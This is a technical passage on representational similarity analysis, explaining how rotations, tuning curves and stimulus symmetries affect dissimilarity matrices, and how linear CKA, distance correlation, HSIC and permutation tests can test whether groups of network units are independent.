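The cosine distance between two patterns depends only on entries of S, so rotations leave it unchanged. A rotation can change the correlation distance, however, because that measure subtracts each pattern's mean. The subtraction removes activity along the direction in which all units rise or fall by the same amount, and a rotation can turn a factor into or out of that direction.

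In the rotated code of the original dots, the sum r1 + r2 equals √2 times the colour factor, so each pattern's mean carries the colour. Subtracting the mean, as correlation distance does, removes the colour and leaves only the difference r1 − r2, which depends only on position. The correlation distance is therefore 0 for any two dots in the same position and 2 for any two in different positions. A researcher using it would conclude that this layer encodes only position, although the layer also fully encodes colour.

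This sensitivity is a poor test for mixing, because correlation distance ignores every rotation that preserves the direction in which all units change equally. In a layer of 64 units, such rotations can mix the units thoroughly in the other 63 dimensions. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte prefer to keep each pattern's mean, since a neuron that reads the population can use any difference between patterns. The mean may encode some features, such as stimulus intensity.

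### Tuning determines geometry, but not the reverse

Neuroscientists usually describe a single neuron by its tuning curve, which gives its average response at each value of a stimulus property. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, worked out how tuning curves relate to distances between response patterns. If f(θ) lists all the neurons' average responses to a stimulus with value θ, the distance between two stimuli is the length of f(θᵢ) − f(θⱼ). The tuning curves therefore determine the geometry, which is the full set of these distances (after correcting for any noise).

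Their main example is a population of neurons that respond to the orientation of an edge, each with a bell-shaped curve around its preferred orientation. If the curves are narrow, edges 30 degrees apart may activate entirely different neurons, so their patterns are as far apart as those of edges at right angles. If the curves are wide, the patterns lie roughly on a circle, and edges 30 degrees apart are much closer together than edges at right angles. Changing the tuning width therefore clearly changes the dissimilarity matrix.

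A layer's dissimilarity matrix does not determine the tuning curves of its units. Kriegeskorte and Wei shift and rotate the patterns of the widely tuned population, which leaves all the distances unchanged. Each new tuning curve is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant, and the new set looks quite different. A tuning curve is the projection of the patterns onto a single axis, and many sets of axes fit the same arrangement of patterns. Someone looking for a colour unit therefore cannot tell from the geometry whether a few selective neurons encode a distinction or the whole population encodes it jointly.

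The same ambiguity affects the hypotheses that researchers test with RSA. A model whose features are colour and position predicts the same RDM as a model whose features are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. For this reason, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte warn against interpreting the particular features of the best-fitting model. Even a perfect match between a layer's RDM and the first model's would be no evidence that the layer, or any unit in it, encodes colour and position as its basic features.

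The similarity matrix is a second moment, because it averages products of two responses over the units. Two codes with the same similarity matrix can still differ in their averages of higher-order products. In the original dot example, the product of a unit's squared responses to red-left and red-right, averaged over the two units, is 1 for the separate code and 0 for the rotated code. Computing this average requires the individual activations, so it is no longer an analysis of the RDM.

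### What a linear readout can and cannot excuse

The usual defence of rotation invariance is that the choice of axes makes no difference to whatever reads the code. A linear readout computes a weighted sum of the activations. If a rotation Q changes the pattern x to xQ, changing the weights from w to Qᵀw keeps the output the same, because (xQ)(Qᵀw) = xw. For example, the weights for reading colour are 1 and 0 in the separate code, and 0.71 and 0.71 in the rotated code. The next layer of a network also starts by computing weighted sums, so a suitable choice of its weights can compensate for any rotation.

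Kriegeskorte and Wei extend the argument to noisy neurons. If the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in all directions and unaffected by the stimulus, rotating the code and its noise together changes neither the information nor the accuracy of an ideal observer. Rotation can matter when some units are noisier than others. Suppose the noise stays with the units when the code is rotated, and has a variance of 1 in the first unit and 3 in the second. A readout of colour then has a noise variance of 1 in the separate code but (1 + 3)/2 = 2 in the rotated code, where it has to weight both units equally.

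*Similarity of Neural Network Models* recounts a dispute over which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues wanted measures that ignore every invertible linear transformation, including stretching, because a following linear layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that, with more units than stimuli, this would make all full-rank response matrices equivalent. They also pointed out that stretching a code affects how a network trains, and argued for ignoring only rotations and reflections. The survey adds that ignoring even these makes no sense when the axes already have a meaning, as in word representations with an axis that runs from "dark" to "bright".

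The defence does not address whether the units encode independent factors. It shows only that a readout with access to every unit could do equally well with either code, which does not mean the two codes have the same kind of units. It also fails once the readout receives only part of the layer, as Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte acknowledge. A readout that receives only the first unit can identify the colour of every dot in the separate code. In the rotated code, that unit is zero for red-right and blue-left dots, so the readout has to guess on half the dots and gets 75% right on average.

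Kriegeskorte and Wei list further reasons why a brain might favour one set of tuning curves over another with the same geometry. Some sets may use less energy or be easier to compute and learn. Neurons also have a limited range of firing rates, and an arrangement of patterns may fit into that range in some rotations but not in others. If the two dot units could only produce values from −1 to +1, the separate code would just fit, but the rotated code would have to shrink by a factor of 1.41, which would halve every squared distance. Many artificial networks have a comparable constraint because they use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Rotating the activations of such a layer usually gives negative values, which a ReLU cannot produce. Researchers who care about such differences can use a measure that ignores the order of the units but not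 rotations, such as the one in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023).

### Different matrices for the same function

RSA can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving different matrices for networks that produce the same outputs. Suppose we double the activations of a network's colour unit and halve the next layer's weights on that unit. The network's output stays the same for every dot, but its RDMs before and after the change are the same as those of the two networks compared earlier, which have a Pearson correlation of only 0.69.

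Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this freedom in networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Multiplying the hidden layer's incoming weights by any invertible matrix, and its outgoing weights by the inverse, does not change the function the network computes. For a task in which the network had to place items in a hierarchy, they found an exact solution whose hidden patterns formed the outline of an elephant. That solution's similarity matrix had plenty of structure, but the structure was unrelated to the hierarchy. Requiring the smallest possible weights fixed the similarity matrix and left only the rotation of the hidden patterns free. Tolerating noise in the weights also required hidden patterns that reflected the task, but tolerating noisy inputs did not.

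Experiments in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) point to the same conclusion. Pairs of representations with near-maximum similarity almost always supported nearly equal accuracy, but so did many dissimilar pairs.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that a much narrower class of changes than arbitrary stretching still alters the similarity matrix. These changes only shift which stimulus evokes which pattern, in a way that respects a symmetry of the stimuli. Because they involve no stretching, they could confound RSA even if arbitrary stretching is unrealistic under ordinary training, which penalises large weights.

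### A ring of four units

Suppose each stimulus is a point on a circle, such as the direction of a moving object, and all directions are equally common. Four ReLU units have preferred directions φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. A unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative, so each unit responds over half the circle. The offset φ sets where the ring of preferred directions starts. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call it a gauge, a physics term for a choice that does not affect the outcome.

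Take four test stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. For φ between 0° and 90°, their patterns are:

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | cos φ | 0 | 0 | sin φ |
| 90° | sin φ | cos φ | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | sin φ | cos φ | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | sin φ | cos φ |

The dot product of any pattern with itself is cos² φ + sin² φ = 1. Opposite stimuli have no active unit in common, so their dot product is 0. Neighbouring stimuli share one unit, which gives:

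ρ(φ) = sin φ cos φ

For neighbouring stimuli, ρ is 0 at φ = 0° and rises to ½ at φ = 45°, so the squared distance between their patterns, 2 − 2ρ, falls from 2 to 1. The squared distance between opposite stimuli stays at 2. At φ = 0°, each test stimulus activates a single, different unit, and all four patterns are equally far apart. At φ = 45°, each stimulus activates two units equally and the patterns form a square. Their RDM is then the RDM of the four dots divided by 4, with neighbours on the ring corresponding to dots that differ in one factor. A model with two binary factors would therefore fit the ring perfectly at φ = 45° and fail at φ = 0°. Even CKA, which compares double-centred similarity matrices, gives a score of only 0.82 between the two versions.

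Yet in both versions, and at every φ, the stimulus can be recovered exactly by multiplying each activation by a vector of length 1 in the unit's preferred direction and adding the results. For the stimulus at 0°, the two active units contribute cos φ × (cos φ, sin φ) and sin φ × (sin φ, −cos φ), which add up to (1, 0).

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version of this. When a code is turned by some angle, it responds to each stimulus as the old code responded to the stimulus turned back by that angle. If the readout turns its answers forward by the same angle, its error on any stimulus equals the old error on the turned-back stimulus. All directions are equally common, so the average error does not change. The proof requires that the correct answer turns with the stimulus and that the measure of error does not change when the answer and the target are turned together. If the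 correct answer is the same for every direction, the readout does not have to change. The result also holds with ordinary noise, provided that the noise depends on the stimulus only through the activations.

The similarity matrix for all possible stimuli stays the same after such a turn only if the turn has the same effect as one fixed rotation or reflection of the activations. Without the ReLUs, the ring would meet this condition, and neighbouring test stimuli would have a dot product of 0 at every φ. The ReLUs break the condition because they clip activations at zero, so turning the ring changes which units are active together. The choice of test stimuli can hide this effect, because two nearby stimuli that activate the same two units have a dot product equal to the cosine of the angle between them, whatever φ is.

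On the ring, the RDMs of the φ = 0° and φ = 45° codes differ because of how the units line up with the chosen stimuli, so the difference is not a reliable test of mixing. If the factors are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the stimulus, each unit at φ = 0° depends on only one of them, while each unit at φ = 45° mixes them equally. But test stimuli at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° would reverse the result, with the mixed code now assigning one unit to each stimulus. In data with full rotational symmetry, no pair of axes is special, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the idea of units aligned with factors may then have no definite meaning. Rotating the activations of the φ = 0° code also produces mixed codes that have the same similarity matrix as the original.

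### What trained networks do

To test whether the ring also arises through training, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input from the activations of a hidden layer. They used pairs of independent, normally distributed numbers as inputs, which have no preferred direction. With four hidden ReLU units, the networks learned the ring of evenly spaced directions but did not settle on a value of φ. As training continued, the ring kept turning and the similarity matrix drifted with it, while the code moved between having one coordinate per unit and being fully mixed.

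Larger layers should be safer, because many overlapping units smooth out the effect. For n units that each respond over half the circle, where n is a multiple of 4, the range of the off-diagonal entries relative to the diagonal is:

Δ = (2/n) tan(π/n)

This is 0.5 for 4 units, 0.10 for 8 and 0.025 for 16. But training can undo the protection that more units provide. In a layer of 15 units, updating the weights after every example pulled the units into four directions, and the matrix drifted again. Updating after batches of 100 examples did not cause this collapse, but adding a penalty on total activity brought the drift back by silencing all but four units. The effect is also larger, for a given number of units, when each unit responds to a narrower range of directions.

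The researchers rotated an image of one handwritten Japanese character to 180 angles and trained 1,000 autoencoders on the results from different random starting points. They estimated each network's offset, φ, from the angles to which its hidden units responded. Among the networks with 15 active units, the similarity between two images 25 degrees apart depended on φ (r = 0.76), but the reconstruction error did not (r = 0.03). The CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew (r = −0.91), though the relation was weaker without first normalising the similarity matrices (r = −0.56). Although the symmetry was built into the data, the networks learned their codes in training. RSA would have ranked equally good networks as more or less alike according to an arbitrary offset.

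The evidence from ordinary vision models is weaker. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth showed 360 rotations of the same character to three pretrained models, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2, and compared each model's similarity matrix with a copy shifted to a different starting angle. The CKA varied with the shift. Rotation therefore affects the matrices of general-purpose models, but the experiment does not show that the shifted codes would serve those models equally well. Object recognition probably does not treat all orientations alike, and the researchers present the experiment only as proof that such cases exist.

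### When the symmetry result does not apply

When a task breaks the symmetry, φ affects how well the code suits the task. If upright images matter more than tilted ones, for instance, a code that is especially precise near the vertical is better than its turned copy, and a difference between their matrices may be informative. In some networks, the architecture ensures that every turn of the stimulus rotates the activations, so the similarity matrix stays the same. In others, the matrix changes negligibly because there are many broadly tuned units. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth expect the number of units needed for this to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the stimuli vary.

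A small set of training stimuli can break the symmetry as well. If the ring is trained on only the four test stimuli, the total activity per stimulus is cos φ + sin φ, which is 1 at φ = 0° and 1.41 at φ = 45°. A penalty on activity then favours φ = 0°, where each stimulus activates one unit. If all directions are equally common, the average activity is the same at every φ, and so is the penalty.

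The result does not cover the coloured dots, for a different reason. Turning their square by 90 degrees maps the four dots onto each other but exchanges colour and position, so a task that asks for the colour does not have this symmetry. Naming the factors in the task removes the ambiguity that comes from symmetric stimuli, but rotating the activations still leaves the layer's RDM unchanged, whatever the task. To learn how the units relate, a researcher has to separate them, one at a time or in groups, before computing any distances.

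## Testing whether two groups of units are independent

To test for independence, a researcher can split a layer's units into two groups, A and B, compute a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) from each group's activations, and compare the two. The split recovers some of the information missing from the whole layer's RDM. Rotating the activations within A or within B leaves both matrices unchanged, but a rotation that mixes units of A with units of B generally changes them. In the dot example, each group is a single unit, so the comparison can distinguish the separate code from the rotated code if the distance measure is suitable.

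A researcher should choose the two groups based on a hypothesis or on responses to stimuli that are not used in the test. Groups picked because they were weakly related on one set of stimuli will look nearly independent on that set whether or not they are.

### Comparing two brain regions

Neuroscientists already compare parts of one brain in this way to measure representational connectivity, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did for early visual cortex and IT. Among later studies, *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* applies the idea to 30 regions that cover almost the entire cortex, and cautions that similar RDMs do not imply a direct anatomical connection.

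Such studies look for what regions share. Testing for independence also requires knowing the score two unrelated regions would get, which is often not zero. In *Caveats and Nuances of Model-Based and Model-Free Representational Connectivity Analysis*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and colleagues (2022) simulated two regions that respond to 16 stimuli, four kinds of object each shown in four positions. One region encoded only position and the other only the kind of object. The two regions' RDMs had a correlation of about −0.2.

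The dots give a negative score too. The squared distances for the six pairs, in the same order as before, are (0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0) for the colour unit and (4, 0, 4, 4, 0, 4) for the position unit. The two lists have a Pearson correlation of −0.5, although the units are independent. The correlation is negative because no two dots share both colour and position, so whenever one unit gives a distance of 0, the other gives 4. For two fully crossed factors with k equally distant values each, the correlation is −1/k. With four positions and four kinds of object, this is −0.25, close to the simulated result.

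Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues then added correlated noise to both regions, and the correlation between their RDMs rose from −0.22 to 0.84. They count this as a false positive because the regions still encoded different properties of the stimuli. In a test of independence, however, the result would be correct, because the two regions' activity did vary together. A trained network has no such noise, but a nuisance factor can have the same effect. If image brightness affects nearly every unit, the group of units for colour and the group for position will be dependent even if they have nothing else in common.

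The simulations also produced a false negative. Information about position appeared in one region, and information about the kind of object reliably followed in the other. Comparing the two regions' RDMs directly showed no connection, even after allowing for the delay, because the second region transformed the information instead of copying it.

The dots show how a transformation can hide dependence even without a time course. The units u1 and u2 completely determine the unit u3 = s1 × s2 from the first section. Dots that differ in both factors are the farthest apart in the group {u1, u2}, but they have the same value of u3. The RDMs of {u1, u2} and {u3} therefore have a correlation of −1. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues treat only positive correlations as evidence of a connection, so by their rule these groups are unconnected. They mention distance correlation as a possible remedy for transformed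 information but do not try it.

### Double centring and CKA

A better score needs a fixed zero point, which the cosine of the two uncentred RDMs lacks. This cosine is 0.5 for the colour and position units, and it is rarely near zero because distances are never negative. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, notes that for three stimuli with two-dimensional responses the cosine cannot fall below 1/3. Double centring fixes this. Williams shows that RSA with squared Euclidean distances, double centring and a cosine comparison is identical to linear CKA, which many machine-learning researchers had regarded as a separate method.

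For the dots, every row of the colour unit's RDM has a mean of 2, and so does the whole table. Double centring therefore turns each 0 into −2 and each 4 into +2, and it does the same to the position unit's table. The diagonal zeros change too, and are now part of the comparison. Of the 16 entries, 8 have the same sign in both tables and add +4 each to the dot product. The other 8 have opposite signs and add −4 each, so the dot product and the centred cosine are both 0.

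The general formula shows what a zero means. Let A and B also stand for the two groups' response matrices for n stimuli, with the column means subtracted. Double centring turns the squared distances into −2AAᵀ and −2BBᵀ, and the factor of −2 has no effect on a cosine. The entry of AAᵀ for stimuli k and l is the sum of aₖᵢaₗᵢ over the units i of A, and the entry of BBᵀ is the sum of bₖⱼbₗⱼ over the units j of B. Multiplying matching entries and adding up over all k and l gives:

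Σᵢ Σⱼ (Σₖ aₖᵢbₖⱼ) (Σₗ aₗᵢbₗⱼ) = n² Σᵢ Σⱼ cov(aᵢ, bⱼ)²

The two sums in brackets are equal, and each is n times the covariance of unit i with unit j. The denominator of the cosine has the same form, with covariances inside each group:

linear CKA = Σ cov(aᵢ, bⱼ)² / √(Σ cov(aᵢ, aᵢ′)² × Σ cov(bⱼ, bⱼ′)²)

Each sum runs over all pairs of units, and the sums in the denominator include each unit paired with itself. With one unit per group, CKA is the squared correlation. With larger groups, the numerator is a sum of squared covariances, so it is zero exactly when every unit of A has zero covariance with every unit of B. Linear CKA therefore tests whether two groups are uncorrelated. It also gives 0 for the rotated units, even though they share a full bit of information.

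Subtracting a single overall mean from each RDM would not be enough. Over all n² ordered pairs of stimuli, the covariance of the two sets of squared distances is:

4 Σ cov(aᵢ, bⱼ)² + 2 cov(|a|², |b|²)

The second term relates the squared lengths of the two groups' centred patterns, and it can be negative. In the rotated code, the dots that lie far from the centre in r1 lie at the centre in r2, so this term is −2 and the correlation over all 16 entries is −0.33. In other codes the two terms could cancel and give zero even though the groups are correlated. Double centring prevents this by removing the second term, but it also discards the only evidence that r1 and r2 are dependent.

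Units with a large variance dominate a CKA score, so its size also needs careful interpretation. Suppose each group has one unit with a variance of 100 and one with a variance of 1. The high-variance units are independent of everything else, but the low-variance units are copies of each other. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is 10,001, so CKA is about 0.0001 even though the groups share a unit. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most correlated directions in the two groups whatever their variance, gives an average squared correlation of 0.5. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write both measures as sums over the same overlaps between directions, with extra weights for variance in CKA.

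### Distance correlation

Leaving the distances unsquared turns the comparison into a test of full independence. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and Testing Dependence by Correlation of Distances*, start from the ordinary Euclidean distances between stimuli in each group and double-centre both tables. The squared distance covariance is the average product of matching entries:

V²(A, B) = (1/n²) Σₖ Σₗ AₖₗBₖₗ

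Here Aₖₗ and Bₖₗ are entries of the centred distance tables. Dividing V²(A, B) by √(V²(A, A) × V²(B, B)) gives the squared distance correlation, R², which is the centred cosine of the two tables. Its square root, R, is the distance correlation and lies between 0 and 1.

For the rotated dots, measured in units of √2, the distances in r1 are 1 for the four pairs that differ in one factor, 2 for red-left and blue-right, and 0 for red-right and blue-left. After centring, the table for r1 is:

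| | red, left | red, right | blue, left | blue, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, left | −1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| red, right | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| blue, left | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| blue, right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 |

The table for r2 is the same except that red-left and blue-right are swapped with red-right and blue-left. The products of matching entries add up to 1, and the squares within each table add up to 5, so R² is 1/5 and R is 0.45. In the separate code each unit has only two values, so the unsquared distances are exactly half the squared ones and the distance correlation, like CKA, is 0.

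| Groups compared | Independent? | Pearson correlation of squared distances | Uncentred cosine | Linear CKA | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 and u2 | yes | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| r1 and r2 | no | −0.71 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| {u1, u2} and {u3} | no | −1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.53 |

Only distance correlation separates the independent pair from the other two. The uncentred cosine is even lower for the rotated units than for the independent ones.

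Székely and colleagues prove that, in the population from which the stimuli come, the distance correlation is zero if and only if the two groups are independent, provided the activations have finite means. Their proof uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of an activation x gives the average of cos(tx) + i sin(tx) at each frequency t, and together these averages determine the distribution of x. Two groups are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function equals the product of their separate ones. The squared distance covariance is a weighted total, over all frequencies, of the squared differences between the joint function and that product, so it can be zero only if they are equal at every frequency.

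Székely and colleagues show that if the weights have a finite total, the resulting coefficient approaches the squared Pearson correlation as the activations shrink towards zero. It could then be arbitrarily close to zero for units that are dependent but uncorrelated, such as r1 and r2. The weights they use have an infinite total, which avoids this problem and keeps the coefficient the same however the activations are scaled.

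Tests based on ordinary covariance can miss non-linear relations that the distance covariance test detects. *A Basic Treatment of the Distance Covariance* (2022) gives three examples, each a scatter plot of 600 points with a non-linear relation. The distance covariance test detected all three with p-values of 0.00001, about the smallest possible with 100,000 random shuffles.

Even a perfect measure of dependence does not measure how well a code separates the factors. Suppose again that red-left and blue-right each make up 40% of the data and the other two kinds of dot 10% each. The units of the separate code then have a distance correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.35 for the rotated code, so the separate code scores worse, as it did with ordinary correlation. Requiring independence only *given* a factor, as Funke and colleagues propose, would avoid this problem. *On independence testing using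 the (partial) distance correlation* (2025) describes an extension to conditional independence, but using it here requires the factor values of the stimuli.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

While statisticians worked with distances, machine-learning researchers developed independence tests that use kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two patterns. A kernel implicitly maps each pattern to a point in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares the average position of the real pairs of patterns in this space with the average position they would have if the two groups were independent. Its simplest estimate is the average product of matching entries in two double-centred similarity matrices. The numerator of linear CKA, Σ cov(aᵢ, bⱼ)², is this estimate with the dot product as the kernel.

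Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Statistics in Hypothesis Testing*, proved that the two approaches are the same. Every kernel k defines a distance:

d(x, x′) = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)

The squared distance covariance computed from such distances is four times HSIC. The four is the product of two factors of −2, one for each group of units. The same factor of −2 appears when double centring turns squared distances into dot products.

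Linear CKA and squared distance correlation differ only in the exponent applied to distances between activations. Sejdinovic and colleagues consider the distances |x − x′|^q for 0 < q ≤ 2, where x and x′ are a group's activations to two stimuli. The cosine between the two groups' centred kernel matrices is linear CKA when q = 2, where the kernel is the dot product, and squared distance correlation when q = 1. With any exponent below 2, this measure detects every kind of dependence, given enough stimuli and suitable moments. When q = 2, the distance expands into products of two activations, and only covariances remain after centring.

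The choice of exponent q below 2 still affects how many stimuli a test needs, and Sejdinovic and colleagues found that other exponents can give more powerful tests than the usual q = 1. Researchers can also use a Gaussian kernel, k = exp(−|x − x′|²/ℓ), which Williams shows corresponds to the distance 2 − 2k. This distance grows with the separation between two patterns but levels off at 2. For the rotated dots with ℓ = 2, the centred cosine is 0.38, compared with 0.2 for the squared distance correlation. As ℓ increases, the kernel behaves more like the dot product and the score falls towards 0. A reported "CKA" may therefore measure either correlation or dependence in general, depending on the kernel and ℓ.

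### The permutation test

On a finite sample of stimuli, even independent groups almost never have a distance correlation of exactly zero. A permutation test estimates how large a score could arise by chance:

1. Compute the score between A and B.
2. Keep the rows of A's response matrix in place and shuffle the rows of B's, so that each pattern in A is next to the B pattern of a random stimulus. Each row of B stays whole, which preserves the relations among B's own units.
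3. Compute the score again.
4. Repeat the shuffle K times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

Adding 1 counts the real order as one of the possible orders, so the p-value is never zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001. The calculation is fairly fast because shuffling B only reorders its centred table, so the denominator of the score stays the same. For larger problems, *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation* compares permutations with a chi-squared approximation that needs no shuffling.

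Ecologists use the same shuffles with uncentred distance matrices and call the procedure the Mantel test. *A comparison of the Mantel test with a generalised distance covariance test* (Omelka and Hudecová, 2013) compares it with a test based on distance covariance and mentions several published criticisms of the Mantel test. The wrong zero point doesn't affect the Mantel test's p-values, because the shuffled scores share it, but the test can still miss strong dependence. For example, the groups {u1, u2} and {u3} have the lowest correlation possible, so a one-sided test for high correlations gives them a p-value of 1.

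The permutation test assumes that the stimuli are exchangeable: if the groups were unrelated, every reordering of B's rows would be as likely as the real order. Independent random draws from a large image collection satisfy this assumption, but frames of a video, sentences from the same document or several crops of one photograph do not.

Suppose 1,000 stimuli are made by cropping each of 10 photographs 100 times, and two unrelated units respond only to which photograph a crop came from. Their squared correlation averages about 1/9, because there are only 10 independent observations. Shuffling the individual crops gives an average of 1/999, so the test would reject independence for most such pairs of units. *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association* (2023) describes the same kind of inflation in ecological data when nearby sites resemble each other. Gröger,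 Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recommend restricted shuffles that keep such structure intact. Here that would mean moving all 100 crops of a photograph together, which leaves only 10 blocks to shuffle.

### Why a high p-value does not establish independence

A high p-value may only mean that the test had too little data. The four rotated dots are an extreme case. Their 24 orderings produce only three distance correlations, 0.45, 0.77 and 1, and the actual ordering gives the lowest, so the p-value is 1 even though the two units are clearly dependent.

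Using more stimuli solves this problem. With 40 dots, ten of each kind, that also differ in some property neither unit encodes, R² stays at 0.2 while its average over all shuffles falls from 0.6 to 0.046. Shuffling would then rarely produce an R² as high as the unshuffled value. A test based on linear CKA would still detect no dependence, however many dots were used, because the units are uncorrelated.

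The choice of stimuli can also hide dependence. If two groups respond together only to faces, testing them with landscapes will not reveal the dependence. The test also does not show whether each group blends several factors. With four independent factors, one group could blend the first two and the other could blend the last two, and the groups would still be independent.

To argue for independence, a researcher should therefore estimate how strong the dependence could be. For two roughly normal units with a measured correlation of 0 over 1,000 independent stimuli, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.06. This interval rules out any sizeable linear relation, which a p-value of 1 alone would not do. With a million stimuli, even a correlation of 0.005 is highly significant, and the researcher has to decide whether such a weak relation matters.

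### How group size inflates CKA

Comparing the scores of different groups is harder than testing one pair, because the score that independent groups get by chance depends on their size. Suppose A and B each have p units, all independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the researcher uses n stimuli. Each of the p² covariances between A and B has a true value of zero, but its estimate from the sample has an expected square of 1/(n − 1). (This uses the usual estimate, which divides by n − 1. Dividing by n instead would not change CKA.) The expected numerator of linear CKA is therefore:

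p² / (n − 1)

Gröger and colleagues prove a version of this for groups of different sizes. The denominator contains the squared variances and covariances within a group. Each of the p variances has an expected square of 1 + 2/(n − 1), and each of the p(p − 1) covariances has an expected square of 1/(n − 1). Together they give:

p + 2p/(n − 1) + p(p − 1)/(n − 1) = p(n + p) / (n − 1)

Both groups have the same expected sum, so the square root of their product is that sum again. Dividing the numerator by it gives the approximate baseline:

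expected CKA ≈ p / (n + p)

The result is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages.

| Units per group | 100 stimuli | 1,000 stimuli | 10,000 stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 512 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Two halves of a 64-unit layer would score about 0.24 on 100 stimuli even if they were independent. With 512 units per group and the same number of stimuli, independent groups would look almost identical.

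In real layers the units of a group have unequal variances and correlate with each other, so activity is concentrated in fewer directions. For normally distributed activations, the same calculation then applies with p replaced by an effective number of dimensions:

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the group's covariance matrix. If one direction of a 32-unit group has a variance of 10 and the others have a variance of 1, D is only about 13. The baseline on 100 stimuli falls from 0.24 to 0.11. Two pairs of groups with the same number of units can therefore have different baselines.

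### Correcting the baseline

The inflation comes from pairing each stimulus with itself. For two units with a mean of zero, the squared sample covariance is the average of aₖbₖaₗbₗ over all pairs of stimuli k and l. If the units are independent, the terms with different stimuli average to zero. The n terms with k = l equal aₖ²bₖ², which is never negative, so they push the average up. Unbiased estimators of HSIC leave these terms out and adjust the centring, because the sample means also reuse each stimulus. Their estimates can be negative, as cross-validated distances can.

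Debiased CKA divides the corrected numerator by corrected versions of the terms in the denominator. For the colour and position units it is −0.5, the same as the Pearson correlation of their RDMs. The estimator treats the four dots as a random sample, which would usually contain some accidental covariance. The balanced set of dots contains none, so correcting for it makes the score negative. When the stimuli are a complete design instead of a sample, the ordinary double-centred score, which is 0 here, is appropriate.

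Gröger and colleagues use permutations to correct any similarity score, including those without a known formula for the bias. They shuffle the stimuli many times, and take as a threshold τ the value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For scores with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is:

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

For example, a CKA of 0.10 with a threshold of 0.04 becomes 0.06/0.96 = 0.0625. They tested the method on independent random data with 128 to 2,048 dimensions and 128 to 4,096 samples. Uncalibrated scores rose with the ratio of dimensions to samples, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. For CKA, the results closely matched those of an existing analytical correction. A calibrated score of 0 means only that the measured similarity was no greater than chance would produce, so it is no better evidence of independence than a high p-value.

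Searching through many comparisons adds a further bias. Gröger and colleagues studied the common practice of comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting the highest score. Even with unrelated random data, this maximum grew with the number of layers. They correct for this by repeating the whole search on each shuffled dataset and comparing the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. Someone who tries many ways of splitting a layer and reports the most strongly related pair of groups needs the same correction.

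These biases can change the conclusion of a study. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, represent the world increasingly alike as they grow. Gröger and colleagues re-examined 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The correlation between a pair's linear CKA and the language model's performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. Agreement about which stimuli are nearest neighbours had a correlation with performance near 0.85 both before and after calibration. For k neighbours and n stimuli, the expected chance level of that agreement is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on the number of units.

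Having too few units causes the opposite error. Kang and colleagues held the stimuli fixed and found that small samples of neurons systematically underestimate the CKA between two whole populations, because they distort the main directions in which the stimuli differ. Even the CKA between a layer of the image classifier ResNet-18 and a random sample of its own activity fell well below 1 when the sample was small. For a layer with its variance spread evenly over 50 directions, random projections onto 10 dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.4 with the full layer. Kang and colleagues propose a correction that assumes the variances of successive directions follow a declining power law.

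The correction matters mainly for brain recordings, which miss most neurons. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit of both groups and can usually add stimuli, which lowers the chance baseline without discarding any units.

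## Checking a group of units against named factors

A test of independence can show that two groups of units are unrelated, but not which factors they encode. To check whether a group encodes a particular factor, a researcher needs that factor's value for every stimulus. The researcher computes a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) from these values and compares it with the group's own RDM.

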